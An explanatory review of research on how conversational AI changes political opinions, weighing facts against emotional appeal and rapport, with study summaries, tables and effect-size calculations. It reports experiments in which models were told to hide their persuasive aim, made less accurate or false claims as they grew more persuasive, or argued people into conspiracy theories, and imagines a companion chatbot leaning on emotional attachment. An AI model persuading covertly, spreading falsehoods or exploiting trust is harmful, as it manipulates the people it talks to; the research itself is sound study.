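# Do language models persuade through emotional appeal or through argument?

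## What counts as argument and emotional appeal, and how persuasion is measured

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's political opinions in a short conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on almost 77,000 adults in the UK, in which chats of about nine minutes moved opinion by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers disagree about what in these conversations changes people's minds. The proposed explanations are the facts and reasons a model offers, the feelings and rapport it creates, its tailoring of messages to the individual, and the amount it writes.

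Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and the term is neutral. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use it more narrowly, only for attitude changes that actually occur. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.

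### One policy, four replies

Suppose a campaign group sets up a chatbot to win support for lowering the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. A woman named Dana opens a chat. She has already filled in a form: 36 years old, two children, votes Conservative. She writes that she opposes the change because her drive to work takes forty minutes as it is. The chatbot could send her any of these replies:

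- Evidence: "Main roads would keep their current limit. If one mile of your drive is on residential streets, it would take you three minutes at 20, against two minutes at 30."
- Fear: "Picture a child running out after a ball, and a driver who can't stop in time. It could happen on your street tomorrow."
- Profile: "As a Conservative and a mother of two, you'll see this as a matter of law and order on the street where your children play."
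- Certainty: "This is absolutely the right policy. There is simply no doubt about it, and it will obviously work."

The evidence reply contains an argument, meaning information that bears on whether the policy is good. Both of its sentences are also fact-checkable claims, meaning statements specific enough for someone to check whether they are true. False statements count too, so the reply would contain just as many claims if the council actually planned to slow the main roads as well. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

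The fear reply is an emotional appeal, a message meant to persuade by arousing a feeling such as fear, guilt, anger, pity or hope. The profile reply uses personalization, which means tailoring a message to data about the person, such as their age, political party or personality.

The evidence reply uses nothing from Dana's form, but it fits her closely because it answers the objection she has just raised. Responsiveness means answering the reasons a person has just given. It needs no data about who the person is, so any commuter with the same complaint could get the same answer. Researchers do not always separate responsiveness from personalization. In one of their tests of personalization, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each participant's own written explanation of their view, which is closer to responsiveness than to a demographic profile.

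The certainty reply offers no reason, only conviction, which is the confidence with which a persuader asserts a position. Researchers measure conviction by counting maximizers such as "absolutely", boosters such as "obviously", and hedges such as "perhaps", which signal less conviction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, counted all three to check whether conviction could explain why models beat human persuaders.

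These categories overlap, which causes problems later on. Suppose a driver had hit a child on Dana's street last year. Telling her so would give her evidence about the danger and also frighten her, and it would be hard to do the first without the second. Her fear would be justified. If the story were invented, it would frighten her just as much but give her no evidence about the danger.

Petty and Cacioppo's definition of an argument allows for this overlap. They count as an argument any information in a message that helps a person judge the merits of its subject on whatever dimensions matter to that person, which can include feelings. Their example is an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows two riders in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A smoker over fifty who worries about tar may find the arguments in the list, while a teenage smoker who wants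 to look tough may find them in the mountain scene.

Some features of persuasive text are hard to classify as argument or emotional appeal, even in a careful scheme. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts features into appeals to reason, character and emotion, and puts projected gains and losses under emotion. But a future loss is also a straightforward reason for or against a policy. When a study reports that "factual" messages persuade more than "emotional" ones, or the reverse, the result depends partly on how the researchers separated the two.

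### Two routes to a changed opinion

A message's effect also depends on how hard the listener thinks about it. Two theories from the 1980s describe this, and they still frame research on language models, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026).

By the 1970s, psychologists had found that nearly every variable they studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in the rest. Even expert speakers sometimes persuaded people less than non-experts did. Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these conflicting results. It attributes them to differences in elaboration, which is how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue. A listener who takes the central route examines the arguments, compares them with what she already knows and forms a view on that basis.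 A listener who takes the peripheral route relies on a cue, such as an attractive speaker or a pleasant mood, that can shift her attitude without her processing the arguments.

Which route people take depends on motivation and ability. Dana has a motive to think if she drives down those streets every day, but she may not be able to if she is also minding a toddler while she types. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and the less a person scrutinizes the arguments, the more the cues matter. According to the model, attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, predict behavior better and hold up better against counterarguments.

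Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) contrasts systematic processing, in which people work through the content, with heuristic processing, in which they apply a rule of thumb such as "people generally agree with people they like". Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position. Students who expected to discuss that topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, regardless of how likable the administrator was. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by the administrator's likability but not by the number of arguments. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) similarly found that persuasion depended on the quality of the arguments when the issue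 was personally relevant and on the source's expertise when it was not.

In the elaboration likelihood model, the same feature can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much and in what direction a person thinks. The fear reply could do any of these. Dana might take her alarm as information about how dangerous the street is, or come to dislike the current limit because she now associates it with an unpleasant feeling. The alarm might also push her to look up accident figures, or bias which figures she notices. Neither theory, then, assigns facts to the central route and feelings to the peripheral one. Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, review the multiple ways in which emotions affect attitudes.

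The central route does not guarantee good reasoning either, because people can think hard in a biased way. In the experiments behind the model, a "strong" argument is one that draws mostly favorable thoughts from people who have been told to think about it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that this definition is empirical and contains no standard of good argument. A fallacy that most people find convincing would count as strong. Some psychologists also doubt the division into two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argued for a single route in which cues and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion, though they credited the two-route theories with explaining why something like expertise persuades in some circumstances and not in others.

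Both theories also concern the listener. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) says of research on models as persuaders that a rehearsed, general-purpose argument can still convince someone who thinks it through. Conversely, a chatbot can send Dana a page of statistics, and she can skim it and agree because the chatbot seems knowledgeable.

### When the number of arguments is itself the shortcut

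People may learn to treat length as a sign of strength, because in most people's experience a strong case comes with more detail than a weak one. Someone who follows this rule can be persuaded by the number of arguments without weighing any of them. In the cigarette example, Petty and Cacioppo suggest that a teenager who does not smoke might briefly warm to the brand just because it has twenty reasons in its favor.

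*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) tested the rule by varying the length of a text while keeping its content the same. The researchers first asked 120 students to list what they knew and had done about preserving the environment. A week or two later, the students read three arguments against preservation, strong or weak, each in a long version of about 160 words or a short one of about half that. Other students had rated the long and short versions as equally strong. Students who had listed little were more persuaded by the long version. Students who had listed a lot responded to the strength of the arguments and ignored the length. This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak because each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students, and the difference between groups in the effect of length fell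 short of statistical significance.

Results for the number of arguments, as opposed to their length, are mixed. Wood and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who were apparently using rules of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. A later experiment, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, also compared nine with three and found no significant main effect. In Chaiken's study, the readers who responded to extra arguments were the attentive ones, presumably because they read them.

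A persuader who makes many claims may be giving people more reasons or may only seem to have more. Researchers can't distinguish the two by counting claims, but they can by varying the quality of the arguments. If people respond only to the number of arguments, weak ones should help about as much as strong ones. If people evaluate each argument, many weak ones should do little or even make the case less persuasive. This matters for language models because they can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes.

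### How to compute a persuasive effect

The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, in points on a 0–100 scale, between people whom someone tried to persuade and a control group. In a hypothetical experiment, 400 people rate their support for a 20 mph speed limit. A computer randomly assigns half to a campaign's chatbot that tries to persuade them and half to a chatbot that talks about gardening. Everyone then rates the policy again.

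| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot (treatment) | 50 | 58 |
| Gardening chatbot (control) | 50 | 51 |

The effect is 58 − 51 = 7 points. The treatment group rose by 8 points, but the control group also rose by 1 without discussing speed limits. Opinions drift for many reasons, including the survey itself. The two experiments in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* support the idea that asking the same people repeatedly yields larger effects because it gives them a chance to revise their answers. Researchers can subtract these changes if a control group answers the same questions at the same times. The gardening chat is an active control, so they can also subtract the effect of having a friendly conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used an active control in their 2026 experiments.

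Random groups rarely start out exactly equal, so researchers usually adjust for earlier opinion by fitting an equation such as

opinion after = *a* + *b* × (opinion before) + *τ* × *T*

where *T* is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and *τ* is the persuasive effect. Suppose the treatment group had started at 51 and the control group at 49, and that *b* is 0.8. The head start of 2 points would then account for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the 7-point difference, which leaves an effect of 5.4.

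The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the unadjusted estimate of 7, from two groups of 200, has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to about 12. That is precise enough to show that the chatbot had an effect, but not nearly precise enough to compare two ways of persuading. Without the adjustment, a researcher would need almost 10,000 people per strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two strategies. This is why studies of what makes models persuasive are so large, and why a small study that finds "no difference" between facts and feelings is often weak evidence that they persuade equally well.

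An average shift of 7 points can mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten moved 70 points while the rest didn't move. It is also an average of opinions, which Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, distinguish from intentions and behavior. They warn that researchers often replace all three measures with ratings of how effective a message seems, which may overstate how much it persuades.

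### Four kinds of evidence about what does the work

An effect of 7 points does not show which part of the conversation produced it. To find out, researchers randomize the persuader's strategy, remove one element, code transcripts and correlate the codes with opinion change, or ask participants what moved them. Only the first two methods support causal claims, because they randomly assign participants to different versions of the persuader. The groups then differ only by chance in age, stubbornness, interest in politics and everything else that might affect how much their opinions change.

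To randomize the strategy, researchers write several prompts that each tell the model how to persuade, and a computer picks one at random for each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used eight in 2025, including prompts to give facts, to tell stories and simply to be as persuasive as possible. Because the prompts are assigned at random, a difference in effect between two of them must come from the instructions. But a model told to give facts may also write longer messages and sound more confident, and a model told to tell stories will include facts too. To conclude that facts work best, and not only that the facts prompt worked best, researchers also have to check what the model wrote.

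Researchers can test a feature's effect by running the same persuader with and without it. If persuasion falls when the feature is removed, the feature contributed to it, at least in that setting. But it is hard to remove only one feature at a time. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to messages about as short and as slow as those of human debaters. Shorter messages have less room for facts, but also less room for sympathy and stories. The researchers also imposed the length and speed limits together, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

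Coding transcripts means counting features of the text. Gong and colleagues use software to count words from fixed lists. The software converts the number of matches per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), *r*, into a score of 1 − e^(−0.5*r*), so two matches give 0.63 and eight give a score close to 1. Such coding can establish what persuaders do and how often, but not what happens in the listener's mind. Gong and colleagues also stress that their scores do not show whether a claim is true or an argument is good. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) places models' persuasion on the central route because their messages rely on logic and evidence, and human persuasion on the peripheral route because it relies more on emotion and social pressure. But the theory behind these routes does not justify inferring how readers process a message from its text.

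A correlation between coded features and opinion change doesn't show that the features caused the change. If people change their minds more in conversations with more facts, the facts may have persuaded them, or people who were already open to persuasion may have asked more questions, which the chatbot answered with more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing averages for each randomly assigned prompt instead of individual conversations. Random assignment makes a curious participant equally likely to land in any group, but the prompts could still differ in something other than the number of facts.

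Asking participants what moved them is the easiest method but the least reliable. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that when a survey asks people how information changed their attitudes, many report their current attitudes instead. For example, someone who has always liked a policy might say that a new argument made her like it more. When Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2023), in *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?*, asked Americans how a federal indictment of Donald Trump had changed their views, the answers were overwhelmingly partisan and implied implausibly large effects. Both teams prefer to ask people what they would have thought without the information.

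Questions about the persuader have a similar weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that, in their own ratings, people who were persuaded may have rated their partner highly on everything, including both its facts and its emotional pull. People also don't reliably know their own reasons. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered participants' answers to a political survey and showed them the altered versions. Participants corrected only half of the changes. Some also had to explain the altered answers, and they gave arguments for positions they had never taken. Their attitudes then shifted toward those positions considerably more than the attitudes of participants who did not have to explain.

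## The case that models persuade with facts and reasons

Many of the researchers who ran the largest experiments think language models change minds mainly by giving people relevant facts and reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand came to this view after using models to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Kobi Hackenburg and Ben Tappin reached it after having models argue about British politics with tens of thousands of people.

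Their explanation is that Dana has less reason to oppose the policy once she learns that the main roads will keep their current limit. This doesn't require her to like the chatbot, or the chatbot to have any information about her beyond her objection. Most people have studied only a few policies closely, so a persuader with enough facts can usually find one that the listener hasn't heard.

Theories of politically motivated reasoning hold that people accept or reject evidence according to whether it suits their side. If so, facts would be a poor tool for changing political opinions, and appeals to the listener's values or group would work better. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast these theories with other research, including Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). That research finds that new information moves people's attitudes in the direction of the information, largely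 regardless of what they believed before. The two views predict that different instructions will make a model most persuasive, and an experiment can test this.

### Eight ways to instruct a model

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. They recruited 42,357 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some people joined more than one study, and the reported total of 76,977 participants counts them once for each.

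Each participant read one of 707 policy positions, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences, and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with one of 19 models, which had instructions to argue for the position and hide that it was trying to persuade them. People in the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten. Afterwards they gave the same three ratings again.

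Each persuasive chat used one of eight strategy prompts, picked at random. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the table gives each other prompt's effect as the difference in points from the basic prompt. The third study used only commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, two versions of its GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok-3.

| Strategy prompt | What it told the model to do | Effect, all studies | Effect, third study | Claims per chat, third study |
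|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new evidence, data and expert opinion | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Mix any of the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that people in the listener's community agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
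| Storytelling | Tell sympathetic stories with emotional details | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Models told to use facts (the information prompt) moved opinion by 10.60 points compared with the control group. Models given no strategy (the basic prompt) moved it by 8.34, so the instruction to use facts made them 27% more persuasive. The next two most persuasive prompts, mega and debate, also encouraged models to give many reasons. Storytelling and norms, which come from research on how people persuade each other, were no more persuasive overall than the basic prompt, and moral reframing and deep canvassing were less persuasive.

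The information prompt came first in three of the four sets of chats. The exception was a set in the first study that covered only ten issues and used models of very different sizes. In that set, the debate prompt came first, scoring 1.97 points above the basic prompt, compared with 1.41 for the information prompt, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The models also seem to have followed their prompts. GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations on all the strategies, and under each prompt the requested strategy scored highest on average. The researchers advise treating these grades with caution, because no human checked them.

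### None of the prompts was a purely emotional appeal

The table does not test whether facts persuade better than emotional appeals, because none of the eight prompts told the model to arouse fear, guilt, anger, pity or hope and leave out the facts. Only the information prompt excluded either approach, by telling the model to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals".

Storytelling comes closest to an emotional appeal, since its prompt called for "specific, emotional details". But the prompt also instructed the model to weave relevant facts into its stories, and in the third study the storytelling chats contained more fact-checkable claims than the basic ones. The deep canvassing prompt instructed the model to validate the listener's emotions and then offer evidence, facts or anecdotes. The debate prompt's options included "crisis" and appeals to national greatness, as well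 as cost-benefit analysis.

The experiment compared eight mixtures and found that a model is more persuasive when researchers push the mixture toward evidence. It can't show how far a frightening or guilt-inducing message would have moved the same people, because the researchers didn't deliberately send anyone one. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that would send Dana only the fear reply.

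Some of the losing strategies were also at a disadvantage. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where a canvasser listens at length before making a case. The chats averaged seven turns, so a model that uses several of them to ask questions has fewer left for arguing. Its poor result is therefore what we would expect if models persuade with facts, but it is little evidence about the effect of listening itself. The storytelling prompt told models to describe someone they had recently spoken to online. A chatbot has to invent such a story, and participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that people may see AI as less empathic, so their results show only that these strategies work less well when current models use them.

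### More claims go with more persuasion

If models persuade through facts, then the prompts that produce the most facts should persuade the most. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim from about 669,000 messages, which yielded 466,769 claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, so GPT-4o's counts are reasonably reliable.

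For each prompt in each of the four sets of chats, the researchers then averaged the number of claims per conversation and participants' opinion afterwards, which gave them 32 pairs of numbers. They fitted a line to these pairs, allowing each set of chats its own starting level. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

They also estimated the correlation between the two averages at 0.77, but the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, which is from almost no relationship to an almost perfect one. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Although the sample was enormous, the correlation is across only eight prompts, so one or two odd ones can change it a great deal.

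In a further analysis, the researchers used machine learning to predict the average number of claims a model would make under each combination of model, training, prompt and personalization. These predictions explained 44% of the variation in average persuasive effect between combinations, or 75% among only the models whose developers had done the training. Because the percentages describe averages, they don't show how much the number of claims explains why one person changed her mind and another didn't, which depends on much else.

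A worked example shows how much the slope could account for. The researchers used another machine-learning model to pick out the 500 conversations that they expected to be the most persuasive, based on the combination in use. These contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all persuasive conversations. The slope predicts a gain of

(22.5 − 5.6) × 0.30 ≈ 5.1 points.

The actual effects were 15.9 points for the selected conversations and 9.4 for the average conversation, a gain of 6.5. By this estimate, additional claims could account for most of what a campaign would gain by choosing the best available model, training and prompt. The predicted gain ranges from 3.9 to 6.4 points across the slope's interval. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the slope and the actual gain come from the same experiments.

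Participants' own impressions also fit this account. After the chat, they rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot". Prompts that scored higher on this rating were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90. This eases the worry that GPT-4o counted claims in a biased way, but such ratings are too unreliable to show much else.

Two other findings suggest that the pattern isn't limited to these models. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best. Newer models also appear to supply more facts without being asked. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 persuasion prompt on 60 of the same positions and found 2.01 claims per message, against 0.70 in the original studies. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but this was not a controlled comparison.

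### Why the count is still a correlation

The computer assigned the prompts at random, but not the number of claims. The information prompt raised the number of claims from 4 to 22, but it also told the model to present information "clearly and authoritatively", cite experts, use analogies and deal with common misconceptions. Any of these could have persuaded people. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the tone, length and quality of the arguments the same.

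In the study's own tables, more claims did not always go with more persuasion. In the third study, the norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less. A statistic about how many neighbors support a policy is a fact-checkable claim, but it is weak evidence that the policy is good. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5.

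These cases are consistent with the view that reasons persuade, because a person who weighs reasons should respond to good ones and ignore irrelevant ones. But they count against the simpler idea that every additional claim adds 0.30 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a method called reward modeling to make models more persuasive. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would persuade someone most. At each turn of a chat, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive and increased the number of claims they made, which the researchers take as more support for the role of information.

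But reward modeling added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the improvement. For the commercial models in the third study, reward modeling added 0.32 claims and 0.80 points, and the same calculation accounts for about 0.1 of those points. The figure of 0.30 points per claim comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to training. Still, something other than the number of facts must have changed. The method could have picked replies with better facts, which would be consistent with Costello and Hackenburg, or replies that were warmer or more confident, but we can't tell which from the number of claims.

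The number of claims better explains the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers treat them as equal in size but different in training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Without the information prompt, it made 9.4 claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the older one. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for a little under 2 of the 3.3 points between them in those conversations. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, so the way developers train a model can matter more than its size. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

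### What happens without the facts

Every prompt in the UK studies allowed the model to use evidence. Costello and colleagues ran a more direct test by forbidding the model to use evidence in their work on conspiracy theories.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss a theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence fitted to each person's version. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. One long-standing explanation of conspiracy beliefs is that they satisfy psychological needs and protect people's place in a group, so believers in some sense want to believe and will ignore evidence against them. The paper proposed instead that earlier corrections may have failed because the evidence wasn't compelling enough and didn't address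 what the person actually believed.

Evidence needs to be fitted to the person because people who believe the same conspiracy theory often give different reasons for it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked people to describe their belief and what they thought supported it. Among the 112 participants who wrote about the "Great Replacement" theory, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. A leaflet that rebuts the most common claims would miss most of these, but a model can answer whatever a particular person brings up. This is responsiveness, although researchers often call such dialogues personalized.

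The 2024 experiment could not show that the evidence was what reduced belief, because GPT-4 Turbo's replies were also polite and patient and showed interest in what people thought. Costello and colleagues varied the conversation in a later experiment, *Just the facts*, in which 1,297 people took part in one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. In some versions the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others the model kept its explanations short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these.

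In one version the model tried to persuade people but could not present counterevidence. This was the only version that had no detectable effect.

This result is the best evidence for the facts view because it comes from a direct experimental comparison. Without evidence, the model was still polite, fluent and instructed to persuade, but it had no detectable effect. When it gave only facts and made no further effort to persuade, people still changed their minds. The version with short explanations suggests that persuasion doesn't require a lot of text either, at least for this kind of belief.

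The experiment was large enough to show that most of the effect disappears without evidence, but too small to show that rapport or emotion contributes nothing. If the eight groups were about equal, each had around 160 people. The results of Rabb and colleagues' similar experiment imply that belief after the conversation, adjusted for initial belief, had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With groups of that size, an estimate of the difference between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points. The dialogues in the 2024 paper lowered belief by 12 to 17 points, well outside that margin, but an effect of 2 or 3 points would have been easy to miss.

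Two other findings from *Just the facts* support the same conclusion, though less strongly. When the researchers analyzed the tactics GPT-4 used, only those based on reasoning helped explain the change in belief, but the researchers had not assigned the tactics at random. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the model's rational, evidence-based approach, but people may not know why they changed their minds.

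Conspiracy theories also differ from policies. Whether a government staged an attack is a question of fact, and it seems that only evidence could properly change someone's mind about it. Support for a tax or a speed limit depends on people's values as well as on facts. A model without facts could still argue to Dana that children's safety matters more than two minutes of her time, and this might persuade her even though it contains no fact-checkable claim.

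### Who is speaking, and who already has the facts

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether people yield to these dialogues because they think of AI as neutral or extremely knowledgeable. The 955 participants each held a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief, and all of them talked to a model that argued with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI tool and others that it was a human expert, and varied whether it wrote in a human-like, conversational tone. Confidence in the beliefs fell in every condition, with no significant differences between conditions.

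The effect therefore doesn't depend on the persuader being an AI. It might still depend on the persuader seeming knowledgeable, since people may defer to an AI tool and a human expert for much the same reason. To rule that out, researchers would need a third group who thought the same messages came from someone with no special knowledge.

Rabb and colleagues had 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory either discuss it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chat about working from home, or read a notice that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no evidence. The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about work and 9.3 points more than the notice. The notice therefore reduced belief by only about 4 points more than the chat about work, even though it contained a clear moral judgement. However, the debunking dialogue differed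 from the notice in being a conversation as well as in presenting facts.

The dialogue in this experiment addressed only false beliefs, and on average it didn't change how favorably participants saw Jews. But among the 266 who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. Programs against prejudice usually work through empathy or contact between groups. Here, correcting a factual belief changed a feeling, whereas an emotional appeal uses feelings to change beliefs.

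A conversation may also persuade people beyond the effect of the facts it contains. In the UK studies, some participants read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting with a model. A message from GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points and one from GPT-4.5 by 6.9, while conversations with the same models moved people about 3 to 3.6 points more. A short text can't build much rapport or answer objections, so roughly two thirds of the conversations' effect didn't require either. The rest could come from the model responding to what the person says, the greater number of facts that fit into a longer exchange, or the social side of a conversation.

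*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also compared dialogue with plain facts. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, researchers asked people who suspected a conspiracy to discuss it with a model for five turns. Some Democrats thought the attack was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control participants, who had either discussed something unrelated or read a fact sheet about the attack. The result shows that the method can work within days of an event, when a model has little settled evidence to draw on. Because the figure combines both control groups, it doesn't show how the dialogue compared with the fact sheet.

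### From policies to candidates

In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade voters in the US, Canada and Poland about which candidate to choose, a decision that might seem to depend more on trust and loyalty than on evidence. The effects were larger than one would expect from research on election campaigns, which usually finds small effects.

Campaigns have traditionally relied on messages that trigger fear, anger, hope or solidarity. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the work of Lin and Hackenburg challenges this habit. According to the commentary, the chatbots persuaded people most when they were calm, stuck to evidence, acknowledged people's concerns and connected their arguments to widely shared values. It contrasts this style with psychological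 strategies such as storytelling.

That description gives facts a large role, but it doesn't separate their effect from the effects of courtesy and shared values. Acknowledging a concern is courteous as well as a step in an argument, and an appeal to shared values resembles the moral reframing that did badly in the UK. If a model is most persuasive when it combines all of these, the facts might be what persuades people, while the courtesy merely keeps them reading. Or people might accept facts more readily from someone who has been polite to them. Evidence about which style went with the most persuasion can't distinguish between these explanations.

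Some of the factual claims that chatbots made to voters were false. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a news report on both studies, notes that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, models supporting right-wing candidates made more false statements than those supporting left-wing ones.

### Where the evidence runs out

Nearly all of this research covers topics on which a model can find plenty of facts. The UK positions were on issues like hospital waiting times, rail services and defense spending, and conspiracy theories make factual claims by definition. Few of the experiments asked a model to change someone's mind about taste, a religious commitment or a friend, where information may matter less and feelings more.

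Even on factual topics, information may not change some beliefs. Kerem Oktar, a psychologist, told the science magazine Nautilus that a belief can tie someone to a family, religion or political group, and that we shouldn't expect information alone to have a large and lasting effect on such beliefs. He also pointed to people who think a subject is unknowable. Someone who believes the climate is too complex to study has a reason to dismiss any finding about it. The antisemitism experiment supports this objection only in part. The dialogue worked about equally well for supporters of different parties, and it reduced beliefs deeply rooted in group identity. But it worked less well on the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories overall.

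The participants in the UK studies were also paid. They could have left after two turns, and most stayed longer, which suggests that they found the conversations engaging. But outside a survey, few people spend nine minutes on a detailed argument about planning law. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the long, information-filled conversations in which models persuade best are also the hardest to create in ordinary life. An emotional appeal can fit into a headline or a ten-second video. Facts could therefore persuade people more than emotional appeals do in a paid experiment, but less on a phone, where people can stop reading whenever they like.

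All of these results also come from survey answers, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Rabb and colleagues' notice is a partial check on this, because people who read that their belief was dangerous had an obvious hint about the desired answer but still changed their belief only a little.

The studies are not fully independent. Rand co-wrote the 2024 conspiracy paper, the antisemitism experiment and the UK studies, and many of the experiments share researchers and methods. Research groups with different assumptions might have designed a better emotional appeal to test against the facts.

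*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can argue people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. People who respond to evidence can also respond to something that only looks like evidence, and few can check twenty claims during a nine-minute chat.

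## The case that emotion and relationship do the work

The experiments behind the view that facts persuade mostly had people talk briefly with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who thinks feelings drive persuasion could reply that feelings matter least in this setting, because the participants had no history with the chatbot and needed nothing from it.

Suppose instead that Dana has talked to the same chatbot most evenings for six months, first about recipes and later about her divorce. One night it writes that it worries about her children on that street. The message contains almost no information, and from a stranger it would be a poor reason to change her mind about a speed limit. But Dana may trust the chatbot's judgment by now, or she may feel bad about disagreeing with something that has been kind to her. No prompt in the UK studies could have produced this kind of influence, because it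 depends on the six months of earlier conversations.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

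Persuaders also often want people to act, for example to donate to a charity, keep using an app, or apologize to a friend after a quarrel. Facts may matter less to these choices than to an opinion on rail policy. People who think persuasion depends mainly on emotion and relationship can still accept that facts persuade. They can say that trust and affection determine whose facts people accept and how carefully they check them.

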